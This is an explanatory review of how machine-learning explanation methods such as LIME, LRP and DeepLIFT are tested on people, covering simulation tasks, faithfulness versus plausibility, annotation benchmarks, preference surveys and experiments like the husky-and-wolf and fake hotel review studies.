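# Human-grounded tests of machine-learning explanations: early studies and multi-task designs

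## Explanation methods and how people can test them

A human-grounded evaluation is an experiment that tests machine-learning explanations on people. Participants, who usually have no special training, receive an explanation of something a model did and use it to carry out a short task. The researchers score the explanation method by how well the participants do. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described this as one of three levels of evaluation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that the field judged interpretability largely by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

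In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) counted 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of those papers offered only individual examples as evidence that the method worked. Experiments with people were uncommon, though they go back at least to the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, one of the best-known methods. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) tested nine methods using three tasks.

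### A classifier and its explanation

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A sentiment classifier for product reviews, for example, sorts them into positive and negative. It learns from a large collection of labeled reviews, and for a new review it returns a probability for each class. Suppose a neural network gives a probability of 0.85 for positive to this invented review of a portable speaker: "Great sound, superb battery, but the strap broke after a week." Suppose also that the buyer gave the speaker two stars out of five, so the correct label is negative. The network is wrong, and we can't tell why from the probability alone.

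A local explanation gives reasons for one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example by listing the words that push it towards "positive" across all reviews. For text, the usual local explanation is an attribution, which scores each word by how much it contributed to the prediction. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call words that count for the predicted class "evidence" and words that count against it "counter-evidence". In the speaker review, "great" and "superb" would probably be evidence and "broke" would be counter-evidence. These labels depend on the predicted class, not the true one, so they would be reversed if the network had predicted "negative".

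*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) describes a real case in which a neural network misclassified a film review as positive. The reviewer had praised Steve Martin as a comedian and then panned the film. The explanation ranked "funniest" and "hilarious" among the important words for the prediction and "disappointment" among the strongest words against it, so a reader can work out why the network was wrong.

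### How the methods score words

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the review with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, and each word's weight in that model becomes its score. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. LIME chooses the linear model g that minimises the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z, where f(z) is the classifier's probability for the copy and π(z) is the copy's closeness to the original. The number of words g may use is capped. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any classifier.

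Word omission, a simpler method, deletes one word, runs the classifier again and scores the word by the drop in the predicted class's probability. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.85 to 0.70 without "great", then "great" scores 0.15. If it rises from 0.85 to 0.95 without "broke", then "broke" scores −0.10.

Gradient saliency needs access to the inside of the network. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the method uses calculus to find how quickly the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. Words get a high score if the output would change quickly. Some researchers discard the sign of the result, but Nguyen kept it to separate words that support the prediction from words that count against it.

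Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes a network's score for a class backward through the layers to the input words. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) brought the technique from images to text in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among the neurons that feed it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Each word receives a positive or negative share of the class score. Arras and colleagues stress the contrast with gradients, which measure how steeply the score would change and are only a weak proxy for the score itself.

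DeepLIFT also works backwards through the network. It takes the output for the review, subtracts the output for a neutral "reference" input that the researcher chooses, and divides the difference into contributions that must add up to it exactly. For text, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used a reference in which every number that represents a word is zero.

These procedures can give different answers for the same prediction. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced DeepLIFT, describes a small network whose output stops rising once its inputs are large enough. In the speaker review, the equivalent would be a part of the network that adds up signs of praise to a maximum of 1, where "great" and "superb" each contribute 1.

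- Word omission gives both words zero. Without "great" the total stays at 1, because "superb" is enough to keep it there, and the reverse holds too.
- Gradient saliency also gives both words zero, since a slight change in either one leaves the total where it was.
- DeepLIFT compares the review with a reference in which the praise signal is 0. Its basic rule splits the difference of 1 equally, so each word gets 0.5.
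- LIME should give both words some weight, because some of its copies lack the two words together.

LRP is a less clear case. Shrikumar and colleagues report that its original rules, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, amount to multiplying the gradient by the input, up to a scaling factor. The product is therefore zero wherever the gradient is zero. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in LIME. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the review, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. These methods need to be tested because someone who sees only one of these word lists cannot tell from it that anything is missing.

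### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how real the task is.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with a diagnostic system. For the speaker review, a shop's complaints team might decide which buyers need a reply, with and without highlighted words. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that such a study should measure how much explanations written by people help, as a baseline. Application-grounded studies provide the most direct evidence for a method, but they cost the most because experts are few and their time is expensive.

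Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with lay people instead of experts, on a simplified task that should preserve the essence of the real one. Researchers can recruit more people for less money and control the conditions more tightly, but they can't be certain that the results carry over to the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim list determining which features of the real task the simplified one has to keep as an open problem.

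Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formula as a proxy for explanation quality. Nguyen, for example, deleted words in order of importance and recorded the share of the text deleted before the prediction flipped. If the prediction for the speaker review flips after "great" and "superb" are deleted, that share is two words out of eleven, or 18%. A lower share means that the method found the decisive words sooner.

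Opinions differ on how far such formulas can replace participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim think formulas suit kinds of explanation that human experiments have already validated, methods too immature for a human test, and cases where such a test would be unethical. Nauta and colleagues collect arguments against relying on user studies. Small changes of settings can generate thousands of different explanations, far more than any user study could test. Critics also object to the pay on crowdsourcing platforms and complain that results from user studies are rarely replicable. Their more fundamental objection is that participants may favour simple explanations that match their expectations, and so penalise a method that reflects the network more closely.

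### Three tasks on one review

Within the human-grounded level, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three tasks.

In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. For the speaker review, one explanation might highlight "great" and "superb", and the other "strap" and "after". Most people would surely choose the first. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe this as a quantitative version of a basic face-validity test. There is no correct answer to score against, only the participants' opinions. Researchers still use such comparisons. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, participants saw six product reviews, each with highlighted words and a narrative explanation from a large language model. They compared the two types of explanation on a set of quality dimensions.

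Forward simulation responses can be scored against the model's output. Participants get the input and the explanation and must predict that output, whether or not it is correct. For the speaker review, the right answer is "positive", because the network predicted that. A participant who answers "negative" because a buyer with a broken strap must be unhappy has labelled the review correctly but failed the task. Nguyen ran into this difficulty and included cases with wrong predictions in the instructions and test questions, so that crowdworkers would understand the difference between predicting the model's output and labelling the review.

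Raw accuracy on such a task is hard to interpret without a control. With two classes, random guessing is right half the time, and anyone who can read the review will often do better than that without help, because a good classifier mostly agrees with a careful reader. The common control is a random baseline, which highlights words at random to show how well people do without a real explanation.

In the original version of counterfactual simulation, participants see the input, the output and the explanation, and state what must change for the model to give a different, desired output. For example, they might have to edit the speaker review so that the network calls it negative. If either of the two words of praise is enough for a positive output, as in the example above, deleting only "great" does not change the output, and participants must delete both words. A list of important words does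 not contain this information, even when every word on it is correct. In a variant of the task, the researcher makes the edit, perhaps replacing "superb" with "poor", and participants predict the new output.

Researchers have since added other tasks, several of which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of user studies. In relative simulation, participants pick which of several reviews will get the highest score for "positive". In a marginal-effects query, they predict whether a change to one feature, such as a second mention of the battery, would raise or lower the score. In failure prediction, they predict when the model is wrong, and in a feature-importance query, they identify which features it uses. Some of these tasks exist because full simulation can be too hard. Rong and colleagues cite Zachary Lipton's point that simulation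 is a reasonable measure only when the model is simple enough for a person to grasp, and that more complex models need easier questions.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in two senses, and the tasks above do not all measure the same one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Highlights on "great" and "superb" are plausible, but they are faithful only if the network relied on those words. It may instead have learned, from a chance pattern in its training data, that reviews containing "week" tend to be positive. A faithful explanation would then highlight "week", even though this would look absurd to people.

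Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. The words that drove one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation looked wrong because it reflected a real fault in the classifier, which is why it was useful.

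Nauta and colleagues point out that when an explanation looks odd, the fault may lie in the model's reasoning or in the method that produced the explanation. Readers cannot confidently tell which by inspecting the explanation, because both faults look the same. In their list of twelve properties of explanations, Nauta and colleagues separate faithfulness, which they call "correctness", from plausibility, which they call "coherence".

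Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They also argue that measuring how well people perform with an explanation does not test its faithfulness. As an example, they imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model more often when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights do not reflect what the model used.

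That argument concerns people who make decisions with a model's help. Jacovi and Goldberg describe forward simulation, in which participants have to match the model's output, as a way to check fidelity for explanations that cannot make predictions of their own. Their invented system could pass this test too, even though the test seems safer. A participant who has noticed the pattern reads the speaker review, judges it to be negative, sees highlighted commas, concludes that the network must have got it wrong, and correctly answers "positive". A high score in forward simulation therefore shows that an explanation carries information about the output, but does not prove that the highlighted words produced it. Forced choice is even less suited to testing faithfulness, because the result depends only on the participants' taste.

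Human tests are still useful, because a faithful explanation that nobody can use is of little value to a complaints team, and only people can show whether they can use it. Jacovi and Goldberg also concede that strict faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any explanation simplifies the model and so must deviate from it somewhere. They ask researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or kinds of input, rather than give a yes-or-no verdict. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both their distinction and the idea of degrees of faithfulness.

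### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give the lowest estimate of how many explainable AI papers include a human study, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of scientific literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 mentioned human testing in the title or abstract. They read those 253, set 16 aside as off topic, and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

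The percentage is too low, partly because both searches covered only titles and abstracts. A paper that reports a user study but leaves it out of the abstract therefore counts as a paper without one. The second search also required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The word "study" was not on that list, so the phrase "user study" did not match by itself. Both searches miss the LIME paper, for example. Its abstract mentions experiments "with human subjects", which does not match the second search, and "interpretable" never appears close enough to "machine learning" to match the first.

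Suh and colleagues foresee part of this objection. They write that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people. Surveys based on reading the papers themselves suggest that the error may be larger, at least for prominent venues. Nauta and colleagues read the main text of their 312 papers and found a user study in 22%, about thirty times the rate in the Scopus search. The participants were domain experts in 23% of those studies, so the studies usually tested lay people on simplified tasks.

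A newer count lies in between. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from recent years of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. About 11% of the papers claimed a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, a small sample but enough to rule out a gross error. The survey did not cover conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

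The three figures describe different populations. Nauta and colleagues covered only papers in selected venues that introduced a method, while the Scopus search included any paper that matched its keywords, even scientific applications where nobody would expect a user study. The 0.7% is a lower bound, and for papers at leading AI and machine-learning conferences, the evidence best supports a rate between one in ten and one in five.

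The existing studies vary a good deal in quality. Thirteen of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found did not report how many people took part. Many studies asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

### What user studies measure

Rong and colleagues gathered 97 papers with user studies from five years of conferences on machine learning and human-computer interaction. They sorted the papers into four categories by what the researchers measured, and one paper can fall into several.

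Trust covers a person's confidence in the model and willingness to rely on its predictions. Researchers measure it with questionnaires or by how often participants accept the model's predictions. Agreement is ambiguous, however, because it can reflect too much trust, as when a participant accepts the network's prediction of "positive" for the speaker review.

Usability is the broadest category. It includes mental workload, satisfaction, ease of use, helpfulness, and whether an explanation helps people detect undesired behaviour, such as bias or reliance on the wrong features. For example, someone might notice from the highlights that a classifier relies on message headers.

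Human-AI collaboration performance applies when the model advises and a person makes the final decision. The usual measure is the share of correct decisions, and the aim is for the person and model together to be more accurate than either alone. In the running example, a participant would decide whether the buyer was satisfied, with the network's prediction and its highlighted words as advice.

The simulation tasks belong to the category of understanding. Rong and colleagues divide this category into subjective understanding, which researchers measure by asking participants whether they understand the model, and objective understanding, which researchers measure with tasks that have right and wrong answers. Results on the two often differ. Across the studies in the survey, explanations tended to make people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on how well they could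 predict or manipulate it.

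## Comparing explanations with human annotations and preferences

In some human-grounded evaluations, participants mark the parts of the input they consider important, and researchers compare an explanation with the marks. In others, participants judge finished explanations. Neither approach gives participants a task to perform with an explanation. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018) describes both approaches and uses the first for its benchmark.

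### Reviewing an explanation or marking features

People who review an explanation see the input, the model's output and the explanation. They can pick the best of several explanations, or correct one by deleting wrong features and adding missing ones. The size of the correction then measures how poor the original was. Such reviews allow a direct comparison between methods, but Mohseni and Ragan also see drawbacks. Somebody has to produce the explanations first, the results apply only to the explanations reviewed, and seeing an explanation may bias the reviewer. For example, someone who sees "battery" highlighted in the speaker review may accept it as important, even though they would never have picked the word themselves.

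In the other approach, which Mohseni and Ragan call "feedforward", people see only the input and its label, and mark the features that go with the label. Their marks do not depend on any explanation, so researchers can reuse them to score any method, including future ones.

Marking has an upfront cost because several people have to mark every item. For a larger successor to the benchmark, described in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) collected marks from ten crowdworkers for each of 1,500 images and documents. They call the process time-consuming, but they paid $0.40 for a batch containing ten new items, or about $600 in wages for the whole set. Cost is therefore a weak objection when lay people can do the marking, but it matters more when the material requires physicians.

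### The 2018 benchmark

Mohseni and Ragan took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, choosing five from each of 20 categories such as animals, plants and indoor objects. Ten participants viewed all 100 on a tablet in random order. Each used a stylus to outline the area most important for recognising the object, or the part without which they could not recognise it. Mohseni and Ragan trimmed the drawings to exact contours to reduce the effect of slips of the hand, then merged them into a weighted mask, in which a pixel has more weight if more participants enclosed it.

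The text data were newsgroup articles, 100 on medicine and 100 on electronics. Two physicians and two electrical engineers highlighted the words a reader would need to recognise the topic.

Mohseni and Ragan then used the image half of the benchmark to score LIME's explanations of Inception v3, an image classifier from Google. They compared LIME's highlights with the masks pixel by pixel to calculate precision and recall. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that people also marked. Recall is the share of pixels people marked that LIME also highlighted.

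Suppose we divide a picture of a cat into small squares. All ten participants enclose the face, which takes up 20 squares, and four of them also enclose the body, which takes up another 60. LIME highlights 50 squares: the whole face, 20 squares of the body and 10 squares of the sofa behind the cat.

- If a square is relevant when anyone enclosed it, the relevant region has 80 squares and LIME found 40 of them. Precision is 40/50 = 0.80 and recall is 40/80 = 0.50.
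- If a square is relevant only when most participants enclosed it, just the face remains. Precision is 20/50 = 0.40 and recall is 20/20 = 1.00.

Over the 100 images, LIME had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.58, so about 61% of what it highlighted lay outside the region people marked, and it missed 42% of that region. Mohseni and Ragan attribute the low precision to irrelevant patches, and show a picture of a cat in which two of LIME's patches miss the animal.

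It is hard to tell how bad these scores are. Mohseni and Ragan do not report the cut-off they used to turn the weighted mask into a yes-or-no region, and in the cat example, changing the cut-off alone halves the precision and doubles the recall. They also did not compare the method with another method or a random baseline. Random highlighting would have a precision roughly equal to the share of the picture that the relevant region covers. A precision of 0.39 is respectable if that region usually covers a tenth of the picture, but no better than chance if it covers 40%.

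### What a mismatch can mean

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni object to comparing explanations with human annotations at all. An explanation may differ from what people marked because the explanation is poor, because the model is inaccurate, or because the model reaches its predictions differently than people do.

When a model misclassifies an input, a faithful explanation can score badly against human annotations, as the speaker review shows. The review's correct label is negative, so annotators would mark words such as "strap" and "broke". The network predicted "positive", and a faithful explanation of that prediction would highlight "great" and "superb". The two sets share no words, so the explanation gets zero for both precision and recall. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring only inputs that the model classifies correctly.

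That precaution does not help when the model is right for reasons that no person would give. *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photograph of an aeroplane for which an explanation method highlights the sky. People would mark the aeroplane, so if the network did rely on the sky, an accurate explanation would get a low score. Similarly, a benchmark of topic words would penalise LIME for exposing the fault in the classifier that recognised atheist newsgroup posts by their message headers.

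Akhavan Rahnama (2023) pointed out in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that when the score is low, researchers do not know whether to blame the explanation or the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes this problem to people's prior knowledge being independent of the model. High scores are ambiguous for the same reason. For example, a program that outlined cats without using the classifier would score very well on the 2018 benchmark.

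To test whether an explanation method identifies what a model used, researchers need to know in advance what the model relies on, which human annotations cannot establish. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a test in which Bastings and colleagues insert into the training data a word that signals the label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the explanation method ranks it near the top.

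Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared explanations of three types of image classifier with eye-tracking records of where people looked, which they treated as ground truth, to find out which type attends to images most like people do. However, they explained one type with Grad-CAM (which draws a heatmap from gradients in a late layer of the network) and two related methods, and the other two types with versions of LRP. If the heatmaps for one type are closer to human gaze, the reason could therefore be the classifier or the explanation method.

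### Disagreement between annotators

People also disagree with each other about which features matter. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 20,000 English social-media posts in which three annotators had each marked the words that supported their label. Agreement on the words was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In a set of 7,000 Portuguese comments marked by two experts, it was 0.62. Researchers usually keep only the words that a majority chose, which discards the disagreement. A weighted mask like Mohseni and Ragan's preserves it, though their text annotations can't capture much variety with only two experts per topic.

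The choice of measure can also change which model appears to agree better with human annotations. Muscato and colleagues trained one version of a classifier on words that most annotators had marked and another on words that at least one annotator had marked. The second version scored higher on overlap with the human annotations (0.495 versus 0.141), but the first scored higher on a measure of how well the marked words rank above the rest (0.745 versus 0.239).

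In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that ambiguous or subjective tasks may have several valid explanations, so no single reference should be the standard. They add that expertise affects how people judge explanations. A lay reader may find a medical explanation convincing because of its technical vocabulary, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is wrong.

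### The case for annotation

Most of the objection no longer applies if researchers want to measure plausibility, because agreement with people is then what they want to measure. Mohseni and colleagues take this position. They assume that the explanations are faithful and write that their benchmark does not measure fidelity. *There is More to Attention* (2025) goes further and argues that plausibility should take precedence over other criteria, since explanations are ultimately meant for people. This priority is hard to accept for the aeroplane, where the more plausible heatmap would hide the network's reliance on the sky. The argument is more persuasive for choosing between methods that have already passed a test of faithfulness.

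Annotations are also practical because a team that keeps changing its explanation method can rescore each version against the same masks, whereas reviewers have to come back for every round. Mohseni and colleagues point out that reviewers who have taken part once cannot unlearn the experience.

The 2021 benchmark also needs no cut-off, because it scores a heatmap by its average per-pixel difference from the weighted mask. Mohseni and colleagues checked these scores against people's opinions by asking 200 crowdworkers to rate Grad-CAM heatmaps for pictures of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. The ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with scores based on the human masks and 0.27 with scores based on a plain outline of the animal. Even the mask-based scores therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the ratings.

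Some of the gap seems to come from the raters. They were harsher on heatmaps that missed part of the animal than on those that extended into the background. They also rated LIME's blocky patches lower than Grad-CAM's smooth heatmaps, a difference that did not match the mask-based scores. Nobody rated any heatmap below 3, even when it covered only one of several animals in the picture.

### Preference surveys

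Preference surveys rely entirely on such opinions. Jeyakumar and colleagues ran a large one in which 455 crowdworkers made 4,970 choices. Each question showed an input, the model's prediction and explanations from two of six methods, and the participant picked the better explanation. A method that people liked as much as its rivals would win about 50% of the time.

For images, participants most often preferred explanation by example, which shows similar items from the training data. They chose it in 89.6% of the comparisons in which it appeared. It also ranked first for audio (70.9%) and heart traces (84.8%). For text, where the task was to classify the sentiment of tweets, LIME ranked first with 70.4%, ahead of SHAP, a method based on game theory, with 59.9%. Explanation by example received only 43.7%, and Jeyakumar and colleagues note that the nearest training tweets could look unrelated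 to the input. They warn that the results show which methods appeal most to people without knowledge of machine learning, not which methods are inherently superior. A picture of a similar ship may reassure people that "ship" is the right answer without showing which parts of the image the network used.

A single vote for the better explanation also mixes several qualities. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, separated them by asking six questions, including whether an explanation matched how the annotator would explain the class, whether it was trustworthy, and whether it was easy to understand. They trained 24 annotators, who rated explanations from 20 methods. On most questions, the annotators preferred heatmaps to lists of concepts. Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a network to predict the ratings. Like annotations,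 the ratings can therefore be reused to score new methods without new participants, but the predicted scores will also reproduce any biases the annotators had.

### A survey of animal pictures

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) presents a smaller survey as a case study in survey design. Zofia Frackowiak carried it out for a master's thesis in 2023 to compare three methods of explaining image classifiers. ACE looks for recurring visual concepts, ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with typical parts learned in training, and RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

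After talking to participants in a pilot study, the team chose ten well-known animals, such as the elephant, panda and zebra, because people recognise them easily and can judge their anatomical features. The methods' different graphical styles had confused the participants, so Frackowiak redrew all the explanations in one format.

In the final survey, respondents saw up to six explanations of a picture, produced by different runs of the methods and shown without the methods' names. They could choose up to two as the best, or none. The option to choose none is an improvement on a forced choice, which produces a winner even between two bad explanations, but Stefanowski does not report how often people used it. Respondents also answered questions about their background and which anatomical features mattered most for recognising each animal.

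The team collected 148 completed surveys from students and research staff and converted the choices into points. ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. ProtoPNet won for most animals, most clearly for the zebra, panda and tiger, while ACE won for the bison and nearly tied for the elephant. Respondents with experience of explanation methods preferred ProtoPNet more strongly, while those without it preferred ACE. The ranking therefore depends partly on who answers and which animals they see. Stefanowski gives no margins of error, so the 120-point gap between ACE and RISE deserves some caution.

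The questions about anatomy gave the most informative result. Choosing ACE correlated most strongly with expecting an elephant's trunk to matter, and choosing ProtoPNet with expecting the mouths of hippos and the stripes of tigers and zebras to matter. Mohseni and Ragan had similarly predicted in 2018 that reviewers would generally pick the explanations closest to their own logic and background knowledge. If they do, preference surveys are open to much the same objection as annotations, because participants would probably not choose an accurate heatmap of a network that recognises zebras by the grass around them.

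Stefanowski concludes that researchers should not reduce human evaluation to the simple satisfaction questionnaires common in the literature. He recommends borrowing from survey research in psychology, running at least a small pilot, designing the interface carefully, and adding questions that help verify respondents' answers. The animal survey supports this advice, because the point totals alone would not have shown the link between people's choices and their expectations. But none of its questions checked respondents' answers against the network's behaviour, so someone could prefer ProtoPNet throughout without understanding the network any better.

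## Using explanations to choose, improve or work with a classifier

Researchers can avoid relying on opinions by giving participants a task that depends on the explanation and has a checkable result. Ribeiro and colleagues ran three such experiments in the paper that introduced LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. They asked people to choose between two classifiers, improve a poor one, and work out what a faulty one had learned.

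### Choosing between two classifiers

Both classifiers in the first experiment sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was the classifier that had learned to rely on message headers. To make the other, Ribeiro and colleagues manually removed many of the words that would not help outside the newsgroups and trained the same kind of model again. The cleaned version did better on a new collection of web pages about religion, 819 for each class, with an accuracy of 69.0% against 57.3%. But the original did better on test posts from the newsgroups, with 94.0% against 88.6%, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the wrong classifier.

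The participants were crowdworkers who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each saw six posts, with the two classifiers' explanations side by side, and picked the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each explanation had at most six words and came from either LIME or a "greedy" method, which removes the words that contribute most to the prediction until the prediction changes, then lists the removed words. The posts were chosen either at random or by a procedure called submodular pick. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants.

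Submodular pick chooses a set of posts whose explanations a person with limited patience can inspect. It gives word j an overall importance I_j = √(Σ_i |W_ij|), where W_ij is the word's weight in the explanation of post i, so a word that matters in many posts counts for more. The value of a set of posts is the sum of I_j over all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. The procedure repeatedly adds the post that raises this sum the most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible value. For example, if the explanation of the first post lists "Posting" and "Host", a second post whose explanation lists the same two words adds nothing, so the procedure chooses a post with different words in its explanation.

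Participants were good at identifying the better classifier in all four combinations. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with submodular pick than with random posts.

A merely plausible explanation is less likely to succeed in this task than in a preference survey. A method that highlighted sensible religious words regardless of what the classifier used would make the two classifiers look alike, leaving participants to guess. The difference between these classifiers was easy to see because one relied on header words, which have nothing to do with religion. A classifier that relied on misleading but religious-sounding words would have been much harder to detect.

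All 400 people also judged the same pair of classifiers, so the result may not hold for other pairs. Ribeiro and colleagues had already tested other pairs with simulated users, in 800 runs. The classifiers in each pair were almost equally accurate on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on test data. The simulated users distrusted a set of artificial noise words and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on them. LIME beat the greedy method there too, but simulated users recognise every suspect word they see, and real people do not. Neither version included users who saw the posts and predictions without explanations, so the results are better evidence for how the methods rank than for how much explanations help.

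### Deleting misleading words

In the second experiment, crowdworkers tried to repair the worse classifier. Each saw ten posts with ten-word explanations and marked the words that the classifier should stop using. They did not know that the web pages existed, so they could judge the words only by meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues then retrained the classifier without the marked words. Ten people in the first round produced ten classifiers. Five new people then inspected each of these, which led to 50 more, and a final round produced 250.

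Average accuracy on the web pages improved, and the differences between the classifiers shrank from round to round. Choosing posts by submodular pick again worked better than choosing them at random. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work by people without any training in machine learning. Participants removed about 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random posts. At least half of the participants chose 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose the same 68.

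This experiment has the best outcome measure of the three, because accuracy on unseen web pages does not depend on anyone's judgement of the explanation. LIME's contribution is less clear, because every participant received LIME explanations and nobody worked from the greedy method's words or from a plain list of the most frequent words in each class. "Posting" occurred in more than a fifth of the training posts, so people might well have deleted it from a frequency list too. The 250 classifiers also provide less evidence than 250 independent ones would, because 25 of them descend from the choices of each of the first ten people.

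### The husky and the wolf

For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a faulty classifier. They picked 20 training photographs so that all the wolves had snow in the background and none of the huskies did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct. The classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations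 and answered the questions again. Three evaluators independently read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, but this hardly matters for the snow result. Only two students failed to mention snow afterwards, so at most two can have dropped the idea, while at least 13 picked it up. Chance would rarely produce so uneven a change. The fall in trust is less certain, because we can't tell from the totals how many students changed their minds in each direction. If seven lost trust and nobody gained it, coin flips would give a split that uneven less than 2% of the time, but if ten lost trust and three gained it, the figure is about 9%.

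The design is a bigger problem than the sample, because no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. A second look alone may have led some students to notice the snow, especially since both errors pointed to it and being asked the same question again suggests that the first answer missed something. This could account for part of the rise from 12 to 25, though probably not all of it.

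The planted flaw also limits the result, because snow is easy to see and name and it decided every prediction. A developer with a real classifier does not know whether there is a flaw to find. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so if LIME's patchy highlights made every classifier look suspicious, trust would still have fallen. The result is good evidence that explanations can reveal a conspicuous fault to people with some training, but weak evidence that they help people tell good classifiers from bad ones.

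### Detecting fake hotel reviews

In all three experiments, people used explanations to assess or repair a classifier. Explanations may also help people who make the decisions themselves, using a classifier's predictions as advice. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested this by asking people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowdworkers had written the fake reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. People are known to be bad at this task, but a simple linear classifier labeled 87% of the test reviews correctly.

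Lai and Tan assigned 80 crowdworkers to each condition. After three training examples, each person judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer. A control group saw only the reviews. Three other groups saw an explanation but not the classifier's prediction:

- One group saw the ten most heavily weighted words highlighted in a single colour.
- Another saw a heatmap, in which darker shades marked the heavier of those ten words.
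- The last saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training data.

The colours did not indicate whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake", since that would have hinted at the prediction.

These explanations helped only slightly. Both kinds of highlighting gave a statistically significant improvement over the control group, but the similar reviews did not. The small gain may have come from the training examples. One participant noticed that the fake review in the training contained many highlighted uses of "my" and "I", and looked for the same pattern afterwards.

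Showing the classifier's prediction made a much larger difference.

| What participants saw with the review | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (Classifier alone) | 87.0% |

Adding the heatmap to the prediction raised people's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, almost as much as telling them how accurate the classifier was. Lai and Tan see this as an argument for heatmaps, because heatmaps put less pressure on people to defer to the machine than a claim of high accuracy does.

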